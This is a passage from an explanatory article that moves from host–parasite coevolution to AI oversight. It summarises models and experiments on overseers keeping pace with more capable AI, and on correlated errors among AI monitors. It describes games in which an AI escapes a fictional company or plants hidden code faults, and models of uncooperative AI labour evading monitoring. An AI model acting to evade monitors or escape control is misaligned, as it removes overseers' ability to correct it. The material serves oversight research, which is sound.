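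Over so many generations, chance alone should have eliminated all but one of the lineages, so selection must have kept several of them, unless the same variant arose twice. *The potential for adaptive maintenance of diversity in insect antimicrobial peptides* (Unckless and Lazzaro, 2016) describes a case in which two fruit fly species acquired the same change in an immune protein through separate mutations. Fortier and Pritchard's method compares longer stretches of DNA and excludes sequences that seem to have been copied between genes, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation for *DQB1*.

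It is less clear why selection preserved the variety. Rare versions of a gene may have an advantage, as in matching models, or people who inherit two different versions may benefit because they can display more fragments. *The importance of immune gene variability (MHC) in evolutionary ecology and conservation* describes the relative importance of these mechanisms as still in dispute.

HIV provides evidence that inheriting two different versions of an HLA gene helps. *HLA Heterozygote Advantage against HIV-1 Is Driven by Quantitative and Qualitative Differences* analysed 6,311 people with the virus. Those with two different versions could display a wider range of viral fragments, and people with a wider range had less virus in their blood. HIV has infected people for only about a century, so it can't have preserved these genes, but older infections may have had a similar effect.

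An epidemic can also reduce the genetic diversity of the population that survives it. Chimpanzees and bonobos have less MHC variety than humans, and some researchers suspect that a virus related to HIV killed many of their common ancestors, leaving mainly those with a few protective MHC variants. *Reduced bonobo MHC class I diversity predicts a reduced viral peptide binding* notes that a population crash could also explain the especially low variety in bonobos. If a virus was responsible, the survivors' descendants may be more vulnerable to a new virus.

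### When immune memory falls behind

Influenza's surface proteins change a little each year, so antibodies from earlier infections and vaccinations gradually bind to them less well. Biologists call this antigenic drift. The World Health Organization recommends vaccine strains twice a year, once for each hemisphere. It chooses the strains for the northern winter in February because manufacturers need about six months to make the vaccine, and the virus keeps evolving in the meantime. In the winter of 2014–15, most of the dominant influenza viruses in the United States had drifted away from the vaccine strain. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that vaccination had reduced the risk of a doctor's visit for influenza by only 19%.

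The World Health Organization estimates that influenza causes 290,000 to 650,000 respiratory deaths a year, or less than 0.01% of the world's population. Human defences against influenza fail often enough to kill many people, but these failures don't threaten the species.

Measles is also an RNA virus with a high mutation rate, but vaccines derived from a virus isolated in 1954 still work. The parts of the measles virus that antibodies attack apparently can't change much without disabling it.

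HIV changes enough within one person to stay ahead of that person's antibodies. In 2003 Douglas Richman and colleagues tested patients' antibodies against viruses collected from the same patients at different times, much as the Belgian team did with its mud. The antibodies often blocked viruses from months earlier but worked poorly against current ones. Some patients eventually make antibodies that block many strains, but usually too late to clear their own infection.

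HIV has killed more than 40 million people. Without treatment, people die on average about 11 years after infection, according to *How fast could HIV change gene frequencies in the human population?*. People who inherited two identical copies of at least one of the main MHC genes develop AIDS at 1.68 times the usual rate or more. Selection could therefore make the human population more resistant, but only over many generations.

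Human evolution was too slow to bring HIV under control, but drugs have done so in many patients. HIV often became resistant to the early drugs within months when doctors used them one at a time. From the mid-1990s, doctors combined several drugs, and the virus needed different mutations to escape each one. These combinations now control the virus for decades in most patients who keep taking them. The same principle protected the bacteria that carried two spacers in every cell.

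### Hosts that met an unfamiliar enemy

American chestnuts once numbered about four billion. In 1904 people noticed trees dying in New York from a fungus that had probably arrived on imported Asian chestnuts. By about 1950 the fungus had killed nearly all the mature trees across the species' range. It doesn't kill the roots, so hundreds of millions of sprouts still come up, but most catch the disease and die back before they can produce seed. The species has almost stopped reproducing, and without new generations it can't evolve resistance.

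Chinese and Japanese chestnuts, which share a long history with the fungus, usually survive the infection. European chestnuts had no such history and also suffered badly, but many recovered after a virus spread through Europe and weakened the fungus. The virus has spread poorly in most of North America. One common explanation is that the fungus is more varied there, which protects it because the virus passes mainly between fungi of compatible types.

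Amphibians have suffered even greater losses from skin fungi called chytrids, although they have both antibodies and T cells. The most widespread of these fungi probably came from East Asia and spread through trade in the twentieth century. In *Science* in 2019, Ben Scheele and colleagues linked chytrids to declines in 501 amphibian species. Ninety of those were probably extinct, another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers, and only 12% of the 501 showed signs of recovery. Max Lambert and colleagues replied in 2020 that the evidence for many of these species was thin and the analysis hard to reproduce. The count is therefore uncertain, but researchers have watched some of the collapses happen.

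In Panama, some frog species began to recover about a decade after the fungus arrived. Jamie Voyles and colleagues reported in 2018 that the fungus had not become milder, but that the skin secretions of some frogs seemed to inhibit it better than before. This suggests that a host new to a pathogen can sometimes adapt in time if enough of its members survive the first epidemic.

### What the survivors had in common

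The most consistent difference between these survivors and losers is that the survivors had a shared history with the parasite, and the same pattern appears in animals. *Host–Parasite Coevolution in Primates* (Zinner, Paciência and Roos, 2023) reports that viruses related to HIV multiply in African green monkeys without making them ill but harm chimpanzees. Herpes B is usually mild in macaques but kills about 70% of infected people who go untreated. When a blood-sucking fly reached the Galápagos Islands in the 1960s, its larvae killed 55% of finch nestlings.

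These comparisons exaggerate the danger somewhat, because a parasite that does little harm to a new host goes unnoticed. "Shared history" also covers several processes. The host may have evolved resistance after heavy losses, or the parasite may have become milder, though the pond record shows that parasites don't always become milder.

Diversity helps a host only if some of its variants resist the parasite. The American chestnut reproduced sexually and numbered in the billions, but very few trees could withstand the blight. A large population is more likely to include a few resistant individuals, but they also have to be close enough to breed. Suppose one chestnut in 100,000 had been resistant. Four billion trees would have included 40,000 survivors, or about one for every 20 square kilometres of the species' range. A chestnut normally needs pollen from another tree, so many of the survivors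 would have left no offspring.

A host's survival can depend as much on whether the parasite needs it as on the host's own traits. A parasite with only one host species has fewer hosts to infect as that species becomes rare. Chytrids can live on amphibian species that tolerate them, and the chestnut fungus can live on some oaks, so both can persist without their most vulnerable hosts. The trade-off that often limits how deadly parasites become therefore gives those hosts little protection.

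### Extinct hosts are missing from the record

Most of this evidence comes from surviving hosts, and this can make their traits look more protective than they are. Suppose 80 of 100 species have diverse immune genes, and disease wipes out half of the species with diverse genes and half of those without. Diversity made no difference to survival, but 40 of the 50 surviving species have it, so someone who studied only the survivors might conclude that it had saved them.

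The pond study has the same problem. The researchers needed a pond where both the water flea and its parasite had lasted for decades, so they could not have chosen one where the parasite had quickly wiped out its host. Trees with large sets of resistance genes and primates with ancient immune genes are also survivors, and nobody can count how many extinct lineages had the same advantages.

Field records can also overstate how often hosts lose to parasites. The best-known disasters mostly involve parasites that people carried to new continents, far faster than they would have spread naturally, so these cases may be poor evidence of what happens in ordinary circumstances.

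Museum specimens occasionally make it possible to test whether a parasite wiped out a host. Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, had two native rat species when black rats came ashore from a ship in 1899. Both native species were gone by 1908. A century later, Kelly Wyatt and colleagues tested DNA from a few preserved specimens and found a blood parasite in some of the native rats collected after the ship arrived, but in none from before. This doesn't prove that the parasite killed them.

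## Mathematical models of oversight racing AI capability

Biologists can sometimes test museum specimens of an extinct host, but nobody has a comparable record of overseers trying to check AI systems far more capable than themselves. Researchers have proposed many methods for this problem, which they call scalable oversight, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using one in production. Much of the evidence on whether overseers can keep up therefore comes from mathematical models, only some of which are based on experiments.

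### A rating for each side

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary. They borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. They had AI models play both roles and gave each one a rating as an overseer (E_G) and another as an adversary (E_H). The overseer's chance of winning is

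1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24% of contests when it is 200 points behind and 9% when it is 400 points behind. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds against it by ten.

The researchers then compared these game ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They expected that models below some level of general ability couldn't play the game at all, that game ratings would rise in a straight line with general ability above that level, and that beyond some higher level extra ability would no longer help. They found roughly this pattern in a simple counting game that has a known best strategy.

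The slope of that line matters a great deal in a race. Suppose each general point adds two game points for the adversary and one for the overseer. If both gain 100 general points, the adversary gains 200 game points and the overseer only 100, so the overseer falls behind despite the same general improvement.

### Four games

Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games. In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question, and a judge that can't see the source material picks one. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player secretly working against them. In Backdoor Code, one model adds a hidden fault to a program and another inspects the result. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and rules on the outcome.

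The table's last column gives the estimated success rate for an overseer facing an adversary 400 general points above it. The estimates include intermediate models as extra overseers wherever they help.

| Game | Who gained more from general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | The judge; the debaters' ratings stayed flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | The villagers, though both sides gained | 13.5% |
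| Backdoor Code | The model that adds the fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The monitor; the escaping AI's rating stayed almost flat | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, because a judge that tossed a coin would be right half the time. Debate looks much safer than the other games, but in those games a player that acts at random almost never wins.

The slopes show who benefits from further progress, not who is ahead. In Wargames the slopes favoured the overseer, yet overseers had their lowest success rate there. In Backdoor Code the slopes favoured the adversary, but even the strongest adversaries won only about half their games against the weakest overseers. More capable models mainly produced more faults that worked, and overseers were no more likely to miss a working fault when a more capable model had written it.

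All the 400-point figures are extrapolations. The tests, run mostly between February and April 2025, used models with general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The estimates extend the straight lines beyond that range and assume that neither side reaches a plateau, although the researchers' own account of ability includes plateaus. The adversaries had also been told to play a role, and a model that had learned to evade checks during training might behave differently.

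The practical size of a 400-point gap is hard to judge. The rating site, now called Arena, gave its top model in 2026 a score of 1506 and a small, cheap model from January 2025 a score of 1274, a difference of only 232 points. The scale may have shifted since the experiments, so the two sets of ratings aren't comparable. Either 400 points is an enormous gap, or votes on everyday answers understate how far models differ on harder work. The second seems likelier, because people can't easily vote on abilities they can't judge.

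### Later tests of weak overseers

Experiments in 2026 used newer models, though none repeated all four games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared a single model arguing its case to a judge with a form of debate in which one model proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem and another criticises it. Debate helped in the three most capable of the five model pairings. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and debate made no difference. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

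The format also affects how well judges do. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weak judges did better in 10 of 12 conditions when the stronger models worked together to resolve their disagreement than when they debated. The finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) comes from a comparison that kept the debater the same and varied the judge. A win rate measured with AI judges may therefore be a poor guide to how human judges would do.

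*The Oversight Gap* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about ratings. It tested nine AI models as monitors on a task where a 20-line program could make the best possible decisions about what to block. The models fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of that program. More capable models did not do detectably better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. When the models were told what to compare, they all scored at least 99.7%. In that task, a monitor's general ability mattered less than whether someone had worked out what it should look for.

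### Chains of small steps

An overseer that can't check a much stronger system may still be able to check a slightly stronger one. If that system proves trustworthy, it can check the next, and so on up to the strongest. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The process succeeds only if every check succeeds, so if the checks are independent, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each check. Five checks that each have a 90% chance of success give an overall chance of about 59%.

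Adding links makes each step smaller but also adds a place where the chain can fail. Which effect is larger depends on how often an overseer beats an adversary of equal general ability. In the even game, the overseer wins half of these contests. In the favourable game, it has a 400-point advantage and wins 91% of them. The table applies the researchers' formula to both games, assuming an 800-point gap in general ability and that general ability is worth the same to both sides.

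| Links | General gap at each link | Chain holds, even game | Chain holds, favourable game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 800 | 1% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 20 | 40 | almost 0% | 9% |

Adding links to the chain can help only when the game already favours the overseer. In the even game, extra links lower the chance of success, because the overseer's chance at each link stays below 50% however small the step, and a long chain is almost certain to include a loss. In the favourable game, four links raise the chance of success from 9% to 33%, but twenty are no better than one.

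When the overseer gains more from general ability than the adversary does, as in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of links rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two links were best for intermediate gaps and one was best for larger gaps.

A successful chain covers only one generation of models, so developers would have to build a new one for each generation. Engels and colleagues point out that if any failure is permanent, the chance of still having control falls exponentially with the number of generations. With a 10% risk of failure per generation, that chance drops below half after seven generations.

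Multiplying the chances also assumes that the links fail independently. If successive overseers miss the same faults, the result could be better or worse than the product. The experiments don't show which, because they tested only single links.

### How a small difference in pace adds up

Suppose that in each cycle of new models the adversary gains 150 game points and the overseer gains 100. Under the rating formula, this 50-point difference cuts the overseer's odds of winning by a quarter each cycle.

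| Cycles | Overseer's wins if the two start level | Overseer's wins if it starts 400 points ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 91% |
| 4 | 24% | 76% |
| 8 | 9% | 50% |
| 12 | 3% | 24% |
| 16 | 1% | 9% |

After eight cycles the gap is 400 points, and an overseer that started level with the adversary wins only about 9% of contests, even though it gained 100 points in every cycle. Giving the overseer a 400-point head start would postpone this outcome by eight cycles, and so would slowing the adversary to 125 points a cycle. The overseer's chances stay constant only if it gains as many points per cycle as the adversary.

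The overseer doesn't need to gain as much general ability as the adversary. If each general point were worth 1.5 game points to the overseer and one to the adversary, a 100-point general gain by the overseer would offset a 150-point gain by the adversary. Under Red Queen dynamics, a slower overseer would have to make up for its pace, and it can do so through a check designed so that its improvements count for more than the adversary's.

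Overseers can also fall behind because there is too much to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) models a review workload that compounds at a yearly rate *g*. If review capacity grows by a fixed amount each year, as it might when an organisation hires the same number of reviewers annually, the workload always overtakes it in the end. If capacity compounds too, at a rate *h*, the workload overtakes it only when *g* is larger than *h*, and the time this takes is

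ln(*s*) / [ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1 + *h*)]

where *s* is capacity at the start divided by workload. Reviewers who could handle three times their present workload, which doubles every year while their capacity grows by 50%, would be overwhelmed in 3.8 years. Starting with twice that capacity would give them another 2.4 years.

### When AI systems build their own overseers

In the pace example, the contests do not affect how fast either side improves. This describes AI development poorly if AI systems do much of the work of building and checking their successors. An overseer that falls behind could then lose the help it needs to catch up.

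EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, included this feedback in *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026). The model divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI systems into two pools. Uncooperative labour is work that a sufficiently good later audit would flag as misbehaviour and that tends to pass the same tendency on to later systems. The rest is cooperative. Four processes change the balance between them:

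- Each pool reproduces itself. In the central estimate, both do so equally well.
- Cooperative labour accidentally produces some uncooperative labour, which the model calls leakage. The central estimate is about 6% of its output.
- Cooperative labour and people build monitoring, *m*, which includes the audits, filters and corrections that deal with known problems. Against it stands *e*, the stock of ways for misbehaviour to go unnoticed. Some of *e* comes from uncooperative labour working to evade checks, and some arises simply because larger and more automated projects are harder to follow.
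- Developers fix the problems they have found, at a steady rate.

The share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers is *m*/(*m* + *e*). If *m* and *e* both double, coverage doesn't change, so monitoring has to keep growing as fast as *e* to hold coverage steady. The central estimate of coverage today is 50%. Developers have fixed a little over half of the misbehaviour that monitoring covers, so fixes stop about 28% of all misbehaviour.

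The model starts with 5% of AI labour uncooperative and human labour five times as large as AI labour. On the central path, the uncooperative share rises to about 25% and stays there. In the equations, this happens because the source of new uncooperative labour shifts. At the start, about 88% of it comes from leakage, before any fixes. As AI labour outgrows human labour, the uncooperative pool's own reproduction becomes the main source. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter explanation of the model, presents this shift as the reason to expect new problems.

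Suppose there are 100 units of AI labour, 25 of them uncooperative, and human labour has become negligible. The 25 uncooperative units produce another 25, and the 75 cooperative units leak about 4.7 more, for a total of 29.7. Coverage has fallen to about 34% by then, so fixes catch 19% of this, or 5.6 units. The remaining 24 make up a quarter of the new labour, which totals 96 because some of the caught work goes to waste. The uncooperative share therefore stays at 25% from one generation to the next.

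The central path takes about a year to reach parity, the point at which AI labour equals human labour. The uncooperative share passes 10%, the post's threshold for high risk, about 1.4 years after parity, and takes more than five years after parity to pass 20%. These dates are rough, and actual progress may already be ahead of them. Parity in the model means that AI help doubles the speed of progress, and METR's October 2026 assessment found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before. If AI labour caused that acceleration, Anthropic has already reached parity.

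### What would keep the uncooperative share low

The uncooperative share would stay below 10% if there were about three times as much monitoring relative to spending on AI development, or if developers fixed known problems about six times as fast. Fixing problems even faster has a limited effect because developers can fix only what they have found, and even an extremely high rate leaves the share at about 8%. The share would also stay below 10% if leakage were half the central estimate, or if uncooperative labour were about 30% worse at reproducing itself.

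The post gives two figures for how good monitoring has to be compared with evasion. The text says that evasion's advantage must be below 0.7, while a graph caption says that monitoring needs an advantage of about three times. The central estimate is that a unit of uncooperative labour produces twice as much evasion as a unit of cooperative labour produces monitoring. This is mainly because an uncooperative system is likely to devote more of its labour to the contest, since getting caught once could end it. The post identifies no obvious built-in advantage for either side. The caption's figure matches the improvement needed to move from 2 to 0.7, which is about 2.9 times. At 0.7, a unit of cooperative labour would produce about 1.4 times as much monitoring as a unit of uncooperative labour produces evasion, not three times as much. Reaching 0.7 is enough only if the same improvement also applies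 to the problems that arise from growth alone.

Developers can't conclude from a low rate of observed misbehaviour that development is on a safe path, because the observed rate is the true rate multiplied by coverage. If 5% of AI labour is uncooperative and coverage is 50%, developers observe 2.5%. If the uncooperative share then doubles to 10% while coverage halves to 25%, they still observe 2.5%.

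EleutherAI tested how much the observed rate reveals by running the model with many values for the uncertain quantities. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of runs. Among runs in which observed misbehaviour at parity was no higher than today, 60% ended safely, compared with 29% of the others. The gap was wider when the same test was applied once AI labour had reached five times human labour, at 79% and 22%. But for every safe run, there was an unsafe run whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of it. Observed misbehaviour is therefore more useful for detecting a problem than for ruling one out, though re-auditing old models with newer tools could help show how much earlier checks missed.

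A sudden drop in cooperation would be easier to notice than a gradual one. If a new generation of AI systems were much less cooperative, its misbehaviour would show up before it had time to develop better ways of hiding. This result depends on the model's assumption that evasion builds up only through labour, and it would not hold if a new system were already good at evading checks when it first appeared.

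### How much weight the 25% can bear

The post lists its weakest parameters: today's coverage and its trend, the advantage of evasion over monitoring, how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself, leakage from AI labour, and how good AI is at building monitoring compared with people. These parameters mostly determine the result. The post explains why evasion might have some advantage, but gives no strong reason for making it twofold and acknowledges that it could be tenfold.

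The central estimate also assumes that all current misbehaviour can reproduce itself, which is not yet true, according to the post. If only a tenth could, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. On the other hand, the model keeps most of its rates constant. When they fluctuated moderately, the proportion of safe runs fell from 35% to 25–29%.

The model has no false alarms, since it never corrects cooperative work. If closer monitoring causes more false alarms, as greater sensitivity does in immune systems, tripling monitoring would have greater downsides than the model implies.

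The direction of the effects seems more reliable than the percentages. Labour that reproduces its own faults becomes a bigger problem as AI does more of the work, and getting better at fixing faults can't make up for poor detection.

### A fixed share of effort

Developers often discuss safety in terms of the share of resources they give it. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (October 2026), Li, Gao and colleagues asked what happens if a constant share of AI labour goes to oversight and the rest to making AI more capable.

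Let *A* be capability and *S* the ability to oversee. The amount of AI labour is proportional to *A*, and a share *θ* of it goes to oversight:

- d*A*/d*t* = *c* *A*^(1−β) × ((1 − *θ*)*kA*)^λ
- d*S*/d*t* = *c*_S *S*^(1−β_S) × (*θkA*)^λ_S

Here *c*, *c*_S and *k* are constants. In each equation, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The difference λ − β shows how strongly a field would accelerate if it ran on its own output. The researchers studied the case where this difference is positive for capability, so *A* would become infinite at a finite date. They treat this infinity as a feature of the equations, and their numerical examples are not forecasts.

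As that date approaches, the ratio *S*/*A* falls to zero if the difference is larger for capability and grows without limit if it is larger for oversight. The share *θ* affects the long-run outcome only when the two differences are equal, in which case it sets the level at which *S*/*A* settles. Otherwise, a larger fixed share changes the dates and the amounts but not which side pulls ahead.

Those dates may still matter a great deal. With the paper's illustrative value of λ = 1.4 for capability, giving half of all AI labour to oversight would make the explosion take 2.6 times as long to arrive.

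Increasing the share going to oversight as AI improves can prevent the explosion, but oversight may still fall behind. In an example from Li and colleagues, the share rises just fast enough to hold capability to ordinary exponential growth, and oversight research gets harder quickly (λ_S = 1, β_S = 2). The table shows the result if both quantities start at 1.

| Capability | Share of AI labour on oversight | Ability to oversee | Ratio of oversight to capability |
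| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 68% | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 90% | 12.8 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 43 | 0.04 |

Almost all the labour ends up in oversight, but the ratio still falls towards zero. Slowing the race therefore doesn't guarantee that the overseer keeps up.

Li and colleagues add that a fixed safety budget is still useful, because it can improve oversight over any limited period and leave more time to intervene. They acknowledge that *S*/*A* is only an assumed measure of whether oversight is adequate. An overseer may not need to match the ability of the system it checks. For example, people can check a completed sudoku far faster than they can solve one.

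### Where the models disagree

The models differ most on whether more effort can secure a lasting improvement. In the EleutherAI model, tripling monitoring permanently lowers the uncooperative share. In the fixed-share model, more effort usually changes only the timing. The difference arises because EleutherAI assumes that a unit of cooperative labour always produces the same amount of monitoring, so monitoring can grow in step with AI labour indefinitely. This resembles the special case of equality in the fixed-share model, where the share of effort does determine the long-run result. If monitoring research gets harder faster than capability research does, tripling it once won't secure a lasting improvement.

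Nobody has good measurements to show which is true. Li and colleagues recommend measuring the returns to oversight research as well as its budget, and their result gives a strong reason to do so.

The models also differ on whether more capable systems get better at evading checks. Engels and colleagues found little sign of this in Debate or Wargames, and in Backdoor Code the advantage of stronger models came from something else. EleutherAI assumes that evasion improves with the labour put into it, and that uncooperative AI will devote a larger share of its effort to evasion than cooperative AI devotes to monitoring. In the fixed-share model, the system becomes harder to oversee as it becomes more capable, but it is not an adversary. The experiments by Engels and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of the three, but the AI models they tested were well behind the frontier by late 2026.

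The models differ less on the effect of slowing AI development. The EleutherAI equations measure time by the growth of AI labour, so speed cancels out and a slower build-up leads to the same 25% at a later date. In the pace example, slowing both sides equally only delays the loss. A slowdown helps more if oversight research continues at full speed, because the overseer then gains on the adversary in each cycle.

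The three results also measure different things. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes between the oversight a project needs, its capacity for oversight, and the oversight it achieves, since a company may be able to check something but decide against the expense. In the fixed-share model, *S* is a capacity. A win rate measures achieved oversight, but only in a single contest. The EleutherAI model comes closest to measuring what a developer achieves overall, but it omits cases where the developer finds a problem and chooses not to fix it.

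All of the models leave out the variety that protects slow hosts. Each represents an overseer's skill as a single quantity, and whoever has more of it tends to win, much as a weevil needs a snout longer than the fruit wall is thick. Being rare or having several different defences brings no benefit in such a contest. Real overseers can use many monitors at once, and a varied set might catch far more than its average rating suggests, unless its members all miss the same things.

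## Experiments on whether AI monitors make the same mistakes

An overseer adds a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. How often it succeeds depends on how accurate the two monitors are and on their error correlation, which is how much they tend to be wrong on the same cases. Researchers have measured error correlation among hundreds of AI models, and engineers encountered correlated errors in ordinary software in the 1980s.

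### How often two monitors both miss

Suppose one monitor misses a fraction p₁ of harmful cases and another misses a fraction p₂. Let E₁ be 1 when the first monitor misses a case and 0 when it catches it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the chance that both miss. That average equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance of E₁ and E₂, and the covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The chance that both monitors miss is therefore

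p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study false agreement, in which two monitors accept the same false or harmful item. The first term is the overlap expected if the monitors' errors are independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

The table applies the formula to a monitor that misses 10% of cases and one that misses 5%. The third column halves the first monitor's error rate.

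| Error correlation | Both miss (10% and 5%) | Both miss (5% and 5%) | Share of the better monitor's misses that the 10% monitor catches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 0.25% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 1.5% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 2.0% | 43% |
| Highest possible | 5% | 5% | 0% |

Two monitors can't both miss more cases than the better one misses, so the last row stops at 5%. At a correlation of 0.36, halving one error rate lowers false agreement from 2.9% to 2.0%, while reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 2.2%. The correlation would have to fall to about 0.22 to reach the same 2.0%.

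Correlation between two monitors' errors matters more when the monitors are accurate. If each misses 20% of cases, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the number of cases both miss by about a sixth. If each misses only 1%, the same reduction cuts that number by more than a quarter, but it is still 27 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

### Programs that failed together

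In N-version programming, several teams write programs to do the same job, and the programs vote on each answer. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, working from the same specification and under instructions not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

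In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. For example, more than one programmer used the angle between three points to check whether they lay on a straight line, but forgot that both 0 and 180 degrees indicate a line and allowed for only one of them. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. Knight and Leveson had rejected the assumption of independent failures only for this one program, and said that voting might still be useful, though less so than the theory predicted.

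Two monitors can make the same mistakes without learning anything from each other, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose each misses 1% of easy cases and 41% of hard ones, and one case in ten is hard. Each then misses 5% of cases overall. If case difficulty is the only thing linking their errors, both miss the same 1.7% of cases, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is 0.3.

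Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this reasoning to AI systems that write, review and test code. If these systems were trained on much of the same public text, they may also have learned similar patterns for what normal code looks like, and buying them from different companies doesn't remove that overlap.

Testing can reveal that two programs' failures are correlated, but it can't prove that they are independent when failures are very rare, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If each program fails once in 100,000 runs, independence implies that they fail together once in ten billion runs. Checking that would take tens of billions of tests.

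*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later with programs written by AI. The 48 programs came from many models and used three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 if failures were independent. Most of the faults were in two of the 15 conditions the programs had to check. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

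Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting works well against faults peculiar to one program, but it can't remove a fault that most of the voters share.

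*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in code from 12 models for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Those single-model groups were still more reliable overall, at 94%, perhaps because the strongest models supplied more of them. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference to how often programs failed together.

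### Mixing model families

Overseers who want independent monitors often choose models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. Gorbett and colleagues tested this approach with 15 models from five families on five datasets of true and false claims. They recorded each model's yes-or-no answers and trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true.

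With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But false agreement was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% of false claims compared with 9.8%. With a second kind of probe, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but false agreement was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The rate of false agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so coming from different families is a weak predictor of how often two models will fail together.

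The formula explains much of this. These monitors were not very accurate, so about half of their false agreement would be expected even if their errors were independent, and lowering the correlation does not reduce that half. The comparison was also slightly unfair to mixed pairs, because two families contained only one model each. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When the researchers left them out, false agreement with the second kind of probe was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs. With the first kind, mixed pairs kept their one-point advantage, but it was no longer statistically clear among models of similar size.

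Reading a model's internal activity reduced false agreement. When the researchers adjusted the models' answers so that both methods accepted equally many claims, false agreement was 13.3% for answers and 9.1% for the first kind of probe. Nearly all of the improvement came from better accuracy, as the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors.

The experiment used fixed claims, with step-by-step reasoning turned off in the models that offered it. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another model wrote, which is closer to what a monitor does.

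### A check that needs no answer key

An overseer can measure false agreement directly only if it knows which claims are false, and in real use it often doesn't. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A monitor that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if two monitors each accept both, they share an error.

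Suppose two monitors assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The check detects these six but misses the other four, in which at least one monitor rejects the true claim. The overseer therefore knows only that both monitors accept the false claim in at least 6% of the pairs.

Errors are hardest to find when both monitors accept the false claim and reject the true one. Each monitor is consistent, and their verdicts look the same as those of two monitors that are both right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that further analysis of unlabelled verdicts cannot distinguish the two cases without an assumption about which claims are true. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. For probes, it found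 between 5% and 77%.

Training monitors to be consistent makes the check less informative, because a monitor that never contradicts itself can still be wrong. The check also depends on the two claims in each pair contradicting each other. If both are true, two monitors that correctly accept both will seem to share an error.

Overseers can also rank the claims that both monitors accept and send the most doubtful ones to a person. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on both models' internal activity to find shared errors, but training it on one model's activity worked just as well. A more accurate probe, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, did even better. The classifier's rankings became much less reliable on unfamiliar datasets.

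### Whether better models share more mistakes

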